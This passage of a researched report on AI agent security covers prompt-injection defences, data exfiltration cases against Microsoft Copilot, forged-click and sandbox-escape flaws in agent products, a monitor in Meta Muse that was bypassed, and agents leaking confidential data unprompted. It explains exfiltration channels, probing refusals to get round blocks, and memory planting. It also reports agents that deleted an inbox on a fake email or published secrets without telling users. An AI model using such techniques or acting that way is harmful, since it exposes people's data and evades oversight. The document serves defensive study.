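Some evidence for training is encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned of its coding agent. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running with an automatic safeguard. Willison wants more independent confirmation. In an earlier public challenge, 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email assistant, but he wrote that this does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

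Other researchers are changing the model's design. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token two internal representations, one for instructions and one for data. In the model they examined most closely, a probe could then distinguish instructions from data perfectly from the first layer onward. Planted instructions generally worked less often, but some still worked. This complicates the findings of Ye and colleagues, because it suggests that a model can clearly represent where text came from and still follow instructions planted in it.

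Shilov and colleagues modify attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Their method learns how much to reduce the influence of untrusted text in each of the model's many attention components, so an email can be blocked in some components but remain available to others. The method stopped most attacks by a specially trained attacker, but attackers with full access to the model could still succeed with about three times as much computing.

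Computer engineers have added a boundary of this kind before. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and for decades attackers exploited this by supplying data that the machine ran as a program. Pant and colleagues point out that it took about thirty years of layered defences to contain the problem, including hardware that marks areas of memory as non-executable. That precedent gives some hope, but the boundary is harder to add to a model. A computer can store a document without running it, whereas a model has to process an email to use it, and the same processing determines what the model does next.

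### What would count as a fix

A model that does well on a standard test may still be vulnerable to prompt injection. One open model that Shilov and colleagues tested resisted every attack in a fixed set, but an attacker trained to adapt succeeded 97% of the time. Ye and colleagues explain such gaps by noting that a model may resist attacks either because it has memorised what common ones look like or because it correctly identifies the text as outside data, whatever the wording. Only the second should protect against new attacks, so a convincing test has to let attackers adapt to the defence.

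*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets a stricter standard, modelled on databases. The system must label text as command or data according to the channel it came through, so that no wording can forge the label. A trusted component outside the model must be able to check the label before anything runs. Text labelled as data must never be able to trigger an operation reserved for commands. Better training alone can't meet this standard, because it leaves the decision inside the model. A company might reasonably accept a weaker standard for an assistant that only drafts text for a person to review before use than for one that can send email.

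Even a system that met the strict standard could be misled by an email that contains no command. For example, a message might falsely state that a manager promised this customer a 30% discount, which is the kind of information the assistant was looking for. To catch the lie, the assistant would have to check who sent the message, or the representative would have to ask the manager.

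## How does confidential data leave through an agent?

An attacker who gets the renewal assistant to follow planted instructions still can't see the contract unless the assistant sends it somewhere the attacker can read it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties that together allow this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The third means having an outbound channel, which is any route by which an agent can send information outside the organisation.

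### Why theft needs all three

Theft by prompt injection requires all three conditions: access to confidential data, input from outsiders, and an outbound channel. If the assistant could read strangers' emails and send messages but had no access to contracts, customer records or the representative's other mail, a planted instruction could get the attacker almost nothing they didn't already have. If the assistant read only documents that no outsider could write or alter, the attacker would have no way to instruct it. If it had no outbound channel, it might obey the attacker and collect every customer's price, but it couldn't send the prices outside the company.

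The trifecta applies only to theft. An attacker who wants to change a price or delete a contract doesn't need an outbound channel, and an agent can send a file to the wrong customer even when no one is attacking it.

A single connector can supply all three. The assistant's email connector does, because the inbox holds confidential messages, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. It could read bug reports from any member of the public, open private code, and submit proposed changes that exposed it.

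Willison listed 14 earlier cases of this pattern from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. By September 2026, he had published 30 posts under the label "lethal-trifecta".

### Why outbound channels are hard to list

Suppose the company stops the assistant from sending email, so that it can only show the representative a draft. The assistant may still be able to send data out, because many chat windows display images and links. A web address can contain almost any text, and a browser that tries to load an image sends the full address to the server named in it. If the address contains a customer's price, the owner of that server now has the price, even if no image exists. A link leaks information in the same way, but only when someone clicks it.

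An attacker doesn't need to extract much text. The annual fee and discount in the earlier contract example fit into fewer than a dozen characters, and a password is not much longer.

Tools that only read can also send information. To fetch a web page, an agent has to send the page's address to a server, and to search the web it has to send a query. A company might consider both tools safe because neither changes anything. Willison calls the ways a tool could pass data out "almost limitless".

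Other software may also act on what the agent writes. A messaging app may fetch a link to build a preview, and a security scanner may visit it to check for malware. To list every outbound channel, a company would need to know what each of these services does with the agent's output, including services it doesn't run. The list would go out of date whenever a supplier added a feature. Microsoft's Copilot assistants have had this problem several times since 2025.

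### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can put text into an employee's mailbox by sending an email.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could steal data through Copilot by sending an ordinary email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The email could come from any address, and the victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine material and follow the instructions in it. This is a zero-click attack, meaning one that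 needs no mistake by the victim, only normal use of Copilot.

An attacker could have extracted anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, files and Teams. The researchers could also stop Copilot from mentioning the malicious email in its answer, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

The data left through an image. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a standard browser control, called a Content Security Policy, to limit which servers the browser could load images from on Copilot's page. The list of permitted servers had more than two dozen entries, nearly all of them Microsoft's own. But one, a Teams server, would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted only this permitted server, which passed the data on to the researchers.

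EchoLeak also got past a filter that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection, and past a feature that removed external links from answers. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the researchers published their findings in June. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

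*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the EchoLeak attack the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use. But the only known theft was the researchers' own test, and researchers had already demonstrated similar leaks. Willison (2025), in a note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in the earlier demonstrations, either the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or the attacker could take only certain data.

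### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

A year later, Varonis, a company that sells data-security software, found another way to get data out of the same product. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could take emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes. The codes expire quickly, but an attacker who got one in time could use it to log in to another account.

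SearchLeak required the victim to click one link, which carried the attacker's instructions into Copilot without the victim typing anything. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) explains that the link pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. The usual advice to check where a link leads would not have helped either.

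According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis combined three flaws: a prompt injection, a timing error in the code that cleans up Copilot's answers before display, and a weakness that let an outsider make Microsoft's search engine, Bing, send a request to another server. As in EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June, and that customers had nothing to install. No theft through SearchLeak is publicly known. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Such scores are at best a rough guide to what an attack on an assistant could expose.

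In August 2026 Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which affected the consumer assistant Copilot Personal. One click on a link exposed data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. According to Techzine, the researchers could search the victim's emails for passwords, and Copilot then sent the results to their server by opening a web address with the results attached. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not vulnerable, according to Breached.Company. CoSnitch still matters to employers because people may connect a personal assistant to accounts that hold work material.

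According to the United Nations University (UNU), Varonis researchers worked out how to get past Copilot's defences partly by asking it why it had blocked an action. They kept asking until its answers revealed a way around the block. They also found a way to plant instructions in Copilot's memory that could influence it long after the first click.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in November or December 2025 (published accounts differ). Microsoft partly fixed it in February and finished the fix on 18 August 2026. Breached.Company reports no evidence of real attacks.

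### ReLeak

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the EchoLeak team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three started with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Copilot then collected confidential information using the employee's permissions, and Microsoft's injection filter stopped none of the attacks. The three attacks differed in how they got the data out.

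An agent can leak data through an image in its answer. When Microsoft 365 Copilot included such an image, Bing's servers made a request that carried the data to an outside server. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) explains that the browser's policy covered loading the image but not the request Bing's servers then made. Cato confirmed the leak when its server recorded confidential text from an internal email.

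**Generated files.** By 2026 Copilot could create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the company's storage. The researchers got it to save a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, Microsoft's systems contacted that address, though nobody had opened the file. Cato found the timing and technical details of these requests consistent with an automated link check, which would mean that a process probably meant to protect customers sent the data out.

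Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft's documentation describes these programs as running in an isolated environment, with no network traffic in or out. The researchers got around the isolation and sent data straight to an external server. Antipov (2026) notes in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that agents companies build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code feature, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

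Strict permissions would have limited the damage, because Copilot could retrieve only what the employee could open. But as Tamilselvan points out, permission to retrieve a document doesn't include permission to disclose it outside the company, and Copilot's access checks covered only retrieval.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft made three fixes, all on its own servers, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives their dates. Cato knows of no affected customers or real attacks.

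| Attack | What the victim did | How the data left | Fixed | Source for the fix date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Image, through a Teams server | May 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a microsoft.com link | Request through Bing | Early June 2026 | Daily Security Review |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot) | Clicked a link | Web address that Copilot opened | 18 August 2026, after a partial fix in February | Breached.Company |
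| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Asked Copilot a question | Direct connection from a program Copilot ran | 17 September 2026 | Faisal |
| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Asked Copilot a question | Background processing of a saved file | 11 November 2026 | Faisal |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Asked Copilot a question | Image, through Bing | 15 November 2026 | Faisal |

*AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports another Copilot flaw, which Rubrik Zero Labs presented in August.

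### Has patching worked?

Microsoft can reasonably argue that it has handled the flaws in the table well. Outside researchers found all of them and told Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed each one before the details became public. It made the fixes on its own servers, so they protected even customers who had never heard of the problem. With much ordinary software, a company can remain exposed for months because nobody has installed an update. No customer is known to have lost data through these flaws.

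No losses are known, but some may have gone unnoticed. The victim probably wouldn't notice a theft, since the email could stay unread and Copilot's answer could look normal. The victim's employer might not either, because in most of these attacks the last request came from a Microsoft server outside the employer's network. In an article republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, Varonis explains that security tools on the user's own device could not detect the theft in Reprompt, an attack on consumer Copilot that the company disclosed in January 2026.

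Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is some evidence, because Microsoft runs the servers and is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in saying so. The evidence on ReLeak is weaker, because Cato says only that it knows of no victims, and it can't see the traffic of all Microsoft's customers. The three model providers in Dragos's test also knew of no theft until Dragos told them.

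The fixes also took weeks or months. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and CoSnitch took eight or nine months to repair fully. ReLeak's code flaw took four to seven weeks to fix, and its other two flaws took about 12 to 16. During those periods, anyone else who discovered the same flaws could have used them. Customers had no warning, and with EchoLeak they apparently had no setting that would have helped.

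Faisal quotes the ReLeak team's conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Eighteen months after EchoLeak, a stranger could still direct Copilot by email, and Microsoft's filter for such emails still failed. Copilot could also now create files and run code, and the researchers turned both into new ways to send data out.

SearchLeak used Bing to carry data out, and Microsoft fixed it in early June. By 20 August, Cato had reported an attack that used a similar route and, unlike SearchLeak, did not need a click. The fix had not closed off that type of channel, possibly because SearchLeak depended on three flaws in sequence and Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing a flaw other than the Bing one.

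Cato and Varonis both sell protection against this kind of attack, so they benefit if people conclude that Copilot is unsafe. The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of how unsafe Copilot is, because it depends on how hard people look for flaws. Looking has become easier with AI agents, which Antipov reports Cato used to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. More discoveries could even be a good sign if researchers find the flaws before criminals do, but criminals can use AI agents to search for them too.

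Microsoft's repairs to Copilot mostly blocked the ways data could get out, because nobody knows how to fully prevent prompt injection, which is how attackers get in. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors across the industry usually responded promptly, and usually by locking down the outbound channel. Every large software product has a steady supply of flaws, so regular updates don't by themselves show that patching has failed. But these repairs differ from a typical browser fix, which removes the mistake that let the attacker in.

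Cato's criticism is too harsh if it means that Microsoft should have solved prompt injection by now, since no other vendor has. As a forecast, though, it fits the record better than the reassuring view. The patches removed the known routes within weeks to months, but they give little reason to think that the next feature won't open another. A company that connects Copilot to its contracts should expect more disclosures like these and consider what data Copilot could reach when the next one comes.

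Leaks can be harder to fix in agents that companies assemble themselves. Microsoft controls Copilot, Bing, Teams and the storage service, so it can repair a leak that runs through several of them. The renewal assistant might combine a model from one supplier, an email connector from another and a customer database from a third. Each might work as its maker intended, and the combination could still have all three parts of the trifecta. If the assistant then leaked a contract, there might be no single flaw for any of the suppliers to patch. Willison warns that vendors can't protect customers who mix tools in this way.

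## What can an attacker do through an agent's tools and credentials?

An attacker can do damage through an agent without stealing any data. The renewal assistant can send email in the sales representative's name, so anyone who steers it could send a customer a false price or new bank details for payment. If the company later let the assistant edit customer records and approve discounts, an attacker could do those things too.

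An attacker can get an agent's model to use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose, supply a malicious tool or add-on, or alter the agent's memory. An attacker can also steal the credentials in the agent's connectors and use them without going through the agent.

### Permitted tools used for the wrong purpose

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its owner did not intend. Anthropic saw an example in 2025 while testing a version of its model Claude that works in the Chrome browser. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, the agent received a fake email with instructions to delete all messages "for security reasons", and it emptied the user's inbox without asking. Anthropic has since made its models much more resistant to such emails.

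The delete function wasn't faulty, and the agent had permission to use it. A company can't solve the problem by removing dangerous tools, because almost any useful tool can do harm in the wrong circumstances. Tools can also do more harm together than separately. For example, an attacker who controls an agent that reads and sends mail may be able to take over other accounts, because their password-reset links go to the inbox.

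### Malicious tools and add-ons

Companies often give agents tools written by other firms. Because each tool's description is part of the model's input, a malicious description can act as a prompt injection even if the model never calls the tool. The more familiar danger is malicious code, such as a translation tool that works as advertised but also sends a copy of every document it receives to an attacker.

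Attackers can also tamper with a tool that people already trust. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites a compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs.

Browser extensions, small programs people add to a browser, are another risk. G DATA (2026), a security company, examined several that offered useful functions while secretly copying users' conversations with AI services. One, Urban VPN, was advertised as a privacy tool. Microsoft found another in the Chrome Web Store that collected parts of AI chats and the addresses of pages people visited, and disguised the collection as routine analytics. An extension that can give an agent commands can do more than copy data.

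### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, the Anthropic extension that grew out of the 2025 tests, reads web pages and acts on them using the accounts the user is already signed in to. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX showed that another extension with no special permissions could give it any command. LayerX traced the flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed, to Claude for Chrome accepting commands from any script running on Anthropic's claude.ai website, including scripts that other extensions had put there. In LayerX's tests, the flaw gave access to Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. CyberScoop reports that security staff would often see nothing obviously malicious, and that an attacker could make the agent delete emails that were evidence of the attack.

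In May Anthropic limited these outside commands to nine fixed tasks. Manifold Security, another security company, then found that a rogue extension could still start them. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude for Chrome started a task when a particular button was clicked, without checking whether a person or a program had clicked it. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar, and another works in Salesforce.

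The attacker first had to get a rogue extension into the user's browser, and could then choose a task but not write one. The user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything, unless they had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 in that mode.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. TechRadar counts eight later versions with the same faulty code. The Hacker News inspected the 7 July version, confirmed the flaw was still there, and found no patch by 14 July.

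Anthropic took the extension out of testing in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes new defences against prompt injection, including a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and automatically approves those it rates as safe. The announcement does not mention forged clicks. If forged clicks still work, the classifier may not stop them, because a forged click looks like a request from the user.

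The same mistake had larger consequences in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on a desktop computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed that a browser extension could use Dispatch to run commands on that computer. If an employee had signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension on their home computer could run commands on the laptop. Anthropic accepted the report in May 2026 and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman warns that other Claude features use the same design.

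### Rogue code in Google's agent platform

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer support, financial services and health care. Developers can add their own code to a chatbot, for example to check a number a customer typed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how one person's code could take over other chatbots.

Google ran the added code for all the agents in a customer's project in one shared environment. Anyone with permission to edit a single agent could alter that environment and so control every other agent that used it. An attacker could read conversations or make a chatbot ask its users for their passwords, and the request would look like the chatbot's own words.

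Google managed the environment, so customers couldn't inspect it, and their logs did not record the change. The environment also had unrestricted internet access, even when a customer set up Google's controls to keep the project's data inside a defined boundary. An attacker could use that access to get around the controls.

The attacker needed permission to edit an agent, and so had to be an insider or take over a developer's account. A company that let a contractor edit one minor chatbot had in effect given the contractor control of its other chatbots too. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knows of no real attacks, but it and Google advise customers to review past edits to their agents.

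Agents on Google's Vertex AI platform had a related weakness. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, built a malicious agent that revealed the credentials the platform had given it. Google has since changed how developers deploy these agents.

### Altered memory

Text that an attacker plants in an agent's memory can outlast the session. Suppose a stranger's email leads the renewal assistant to save a note that one customer's proposals should also go to a new address. The assistant could follow that note at every later renewal, even after the representative has deleted the email. Unless the software records where each memory came from, someone investigating a later renewal may find the note but not the attack that created it.

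Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines the threat to also include the document collections that an agent searches, and effects that spread from one agent to another. A false entry in a shared collection could mislead every agent that consults it.

In these examples, the attacker influences what the agent saves to its memory. An attacker who breaks into the agent's computer can change that memory directly, as researchers did with Muse, Meta's personal agent.

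### The Meta Muse flaws

Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, works through the accounts a user connects to it and can make purchases. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. The agent sits inside a container there, a closed-off environment meant to keep it away from the user's stored logins. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything the agent sends out and asks the user for approval when necessary. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta's team assumed at launch that "the agent may be under attack".

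On 20 November the security firm NebuSec showed that one malicious web page could defeat these protections. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, describes three weaknesses that the researchers combined:

- Muse has a built-in browser, which it uses for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. A flaw in this browser let the malicious page run code inside the container.
- Sentinel misclassified some outgoing requests. The researchers could therefore send the user's chats and memories to their own server, and alter both, without triggering a request for approval.
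- A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let them out of the container. They then controlled the whole virtual machine, including the stored logins and Sentinel itself.

The researchers did not reach other users' machines. NebuSec says Meta fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta has not confirmed this. The demonstration involved no real users, though The Hacker News points out that NebuSec does not say whether anyone accessed users' data before the fixes.

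NebuSec also says that each of Muse's controls worked as designed, which is hard to accept for Sentinel, since it was meant to check outgoing data. Cornelißen makes the more useful criticism that the researchers broke the layers one at a time, and no layer made up for the failure of another. Sentinel ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so the kernel flaw exposed both. Cornelißen suggests putting such a control outside the machine.

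Meta had already fixed other weaknesses in Muse. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports one that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. That would have been far more serious than NebuSec's attack, which stayed within one user's machine. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Reuters, 2026) describes another, found by an outside researcher, that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine.

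### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Attackers who steal a connector's token can use the connected service directly, without having to fool a model, because the service treats their requests as authorised. In August 2025, criminals did this to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft.

Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's finding that, from at least 8 to 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

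The attackers queried records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services, and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that credentials were the main target. Attackers could use the stolen credentials to break into other systems, including ones that a company had never connected to Drift.

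On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connector and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

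Revoking the tokens stopped the attackers from using them again, but it didn't recover the stolen data or disable any passwords in it. Each company had to search its own records for exposed credentials and replace them. The attackers deleted some traces of their queries, but the main logs remained, so companies could still investigate.

Thieves could have stolen the same data with the tokens of a conventional program that had the same access as Drift. Nobody has reported that Drift's model made an error, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which is an accurate description of the product.

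### Which flaws are peculiar to AI?

The attacks on Claude for Chrome, Dialogflow, Muse and Drift did not depend on fooling a model, so even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have prevented them. Claude for Chrome had the same flaw whichever Claude model the user selected. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Dialogflow attack "did not touch the model at all". The attack on Muse started in a web browser, and the Drift attackers used stolen tokens. Engineers know how to deal with these familiar kinds of software fault and theft. They can check where a click came from, separate customers' code, patch a browser and revoke a token.

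The fake email that emptied an inbox is different because the agent treated its text as a command, which no conventional mail program would have done. Malicious tool descriptions and planted memories work for the same reason, and engineers have no comparable fix for them.

Ordinary software flaws are more serious when an agent has access to the user's data and accounts. A flaw in a program that only converts web pages to PDFs might expose the pages it converts, but in Muse, such a flaw was the first step towards getting the logins for all the user's connected accounts. A forged click usually triggers one function on one website, but in Claude for Chrome it could start a search of the user's mail.

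Agents also accept commands in ordinary language, so an attacker who can issue them isn't limited to functions a programmer has written. This was the case with ClaudeBleed. Anthropic's limit of nine tasks was a real improvement, although it didn't prevent the forged click.

Companies have to secure the conventional code around a model as well as the model itself. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that a model's mistakes become exploitable once people give it their mail, a memory and the ability to act. This is right about prompt injection, but it understates the problem, because in Claude for Chrome, one of Constantin's own examples, the mistake was in the conventional code.

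### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Dozens of experts from industry, academia and government worked on the list, according to Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025). Each category has examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention. The first six cover the attacks described above, several of which fit more than one category.

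| OWASP category | What it covers | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | The fake email that emptied an inbox |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | The fake email; Claude for Chrome |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone misuses the agent's credentials or access | Claude for Chrome; Muse; Drift |
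| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component is compromised | Amazon Q; Drift |
| Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker gets code to run through the agent | Dialogflow; Muse; Claude Dispatch |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker corrupts stored or retrieved information | Muse |

The other four categories are insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents, which depart from their intended behaviour. Despite its name, Varonis's Rogue Agent fits better under code execution, because it began with a person planting code.

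The categories overlap because some describe how an attack begins and others what happens next. Palo Alto Networks' guide defines goal hijacking as manipulating an agent through its natural-language input, and also gives "prompt manipulation" as a cause of tool misuse. It lists nearly the same results for both, including data exfiltration and hijacked workflows. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds excessive privileges as a cause of tool misuse, which overlaps with the identity category. It also counts misuse caused by an ambiguous prompt, which can happen without an attacker.

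Manifold classed the forged click as indirect prompt injection, using an older OWASP list, which covers applications built on language models. But Anthropic had written the prompt, and the attacker only triggered it. Filters that look for malicious text would find none, so a company that relied on this label might choose the wrong defence.

The list works better as a checklist than as a way to count incidents, since one attack can appear under several headings. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Least privilege alone would not achieve this. In Claude for Chrome, the agent had the same access whether or not the user had turned off approval, but the forged click was much more dangerous with approval off.

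## Do agents leak data when nobody attacks them?

An agent can expose confidential data while trying to do what its user asked. Suppose the renewal assistant defends the proposed price by telling the recipient that a similar customer pays more. It has revealed information about another customer's contract, although no outsider planted an instruction or stole a password.

Researchers have studied accidental leaks less than attacks, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The institute and its Korean counterpart jointly tested whether agents could complete common multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data.

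### Cyberhaven's publishing experiment

In November 2026 the data-security company Cyberhaven released results from a simulated marketing department. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the researchers told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read relevant internal documents, including board materials and customer data, and the sensitive ones were marked confidential. The five models were DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026).

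Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs across five models. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed it in 57 of 60 runs (95%). That leaves 30 disclosures in 40 runs (75%) for the other two models.

In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, entire confidential files became public. In the other 41, the agents disclosed information from the files. Data-loss prevention software can miss such disclosures if it looks only for copies of marked documents. The agents often recognised during the task that information was confidential, but it still became public.

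The researchers also simulated a user who, whenever an agent asked for permission, told it to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 runs with a disclosure, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user. In 54, it published before the user's first reply.

### How much of the 87% comes from the set-up?

The simulated user never refused permission. A real manager might have said no in the 18 runs where the agent did raise the material, and might have asked to see the report in some of the others. But 54 disclosures came before any reply, so more than half of the runs would probably have ended in a disclosure even with a very careful manager.

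The task also made a leak likely, because the agents had to publish something and some of the relevant information was in confidential files. An agent that only drafts a report for a colleague can't make it public by itself. Cyberhaven used one task in one imaginary company, so its 100 runs measure how consistently these models fail at that task, not how often agents leak data in real offices, where permissions and controls differ.

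Software graded most of the runs. People reviewed 29 of them and confirmed that confidential information had become public in every one. They agreed with the software's classification in 26, so the three disagreements must have been about something other than whether a disclosure occurred. If the reviewers chose those runs at random from the 87 in which the software reported a disclosure, probably no more than about a tenth of those reports were false. Their review does not show whether the software missed leaks in the remaining 13 runs.

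On 5 November, Cyberhaven (2026) launched a product for securing agents' data, so it had a reason to choose a task that agents do badly. It did not include the product in the experiment, so the results are not evidence that the product would have helped.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more varied tasks and found lower rates. It measured leaks during simulated office work with invented data. The worst rate was 51%, according to LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026). A summary of that article gives the best rate as 16%, across 125 tasks. These figures date from the spring of 2026, and several of the companies whose models were tested have since released newer ones. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells an office assistant and gains nothing from making such products look prone to leaks.

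### Accidents at real companies

Coding agents have also published confidential material in real use. Researchers at Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public code repositories, and some of the screenshots exposed customer records and unreleased features (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). The affected organisations included Fortune 500 companies and even a leading AI lab, according to Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*.

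The screenshots are stronger evidence than a simulation that such leaks happen, because they came from real companies and were open to anyone. But they are less useful for estimating how often leaks happen, since nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled properly.

A larger collection, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, has the same weakness. It covers 188 real cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The total depends on which incidents Cyera heard about and what it counted as damage. It may be too low because companies have little reason to publicise their own mistakes, or too high because Cyera sells data-security software and benefits from a broad definition of damage. The collection can show what goes wrong, but not how often, because the number of tasks that agents have performed is unknown.

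Four causes recur in these accidents, often together: agents have too much access, people give vague instructions, models misjudge who is allowed to see what, and agents reach their goals in ways nobody intended.

### Too much access

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant exposed production passwords, which open a company's live systems, and access tokens for HR systems. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Developers often keep passwords in these files, along with the settings a program needs to run.

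A conventional program looks up the setting it needs by name in a file and ignores the rest. When an agent opens the file, everything in it usually enters the agent's context, including passwords unrelated to the task. The passwords then go to the model's supplier if the model runs on the supplier's computers, and they may also end up in the agent's answer, its logs or the code it writes. The assistant needed some of what was in those files, so a rule that only allowed or refused access to each whole file would have either exposed the passwords or stopped the work.

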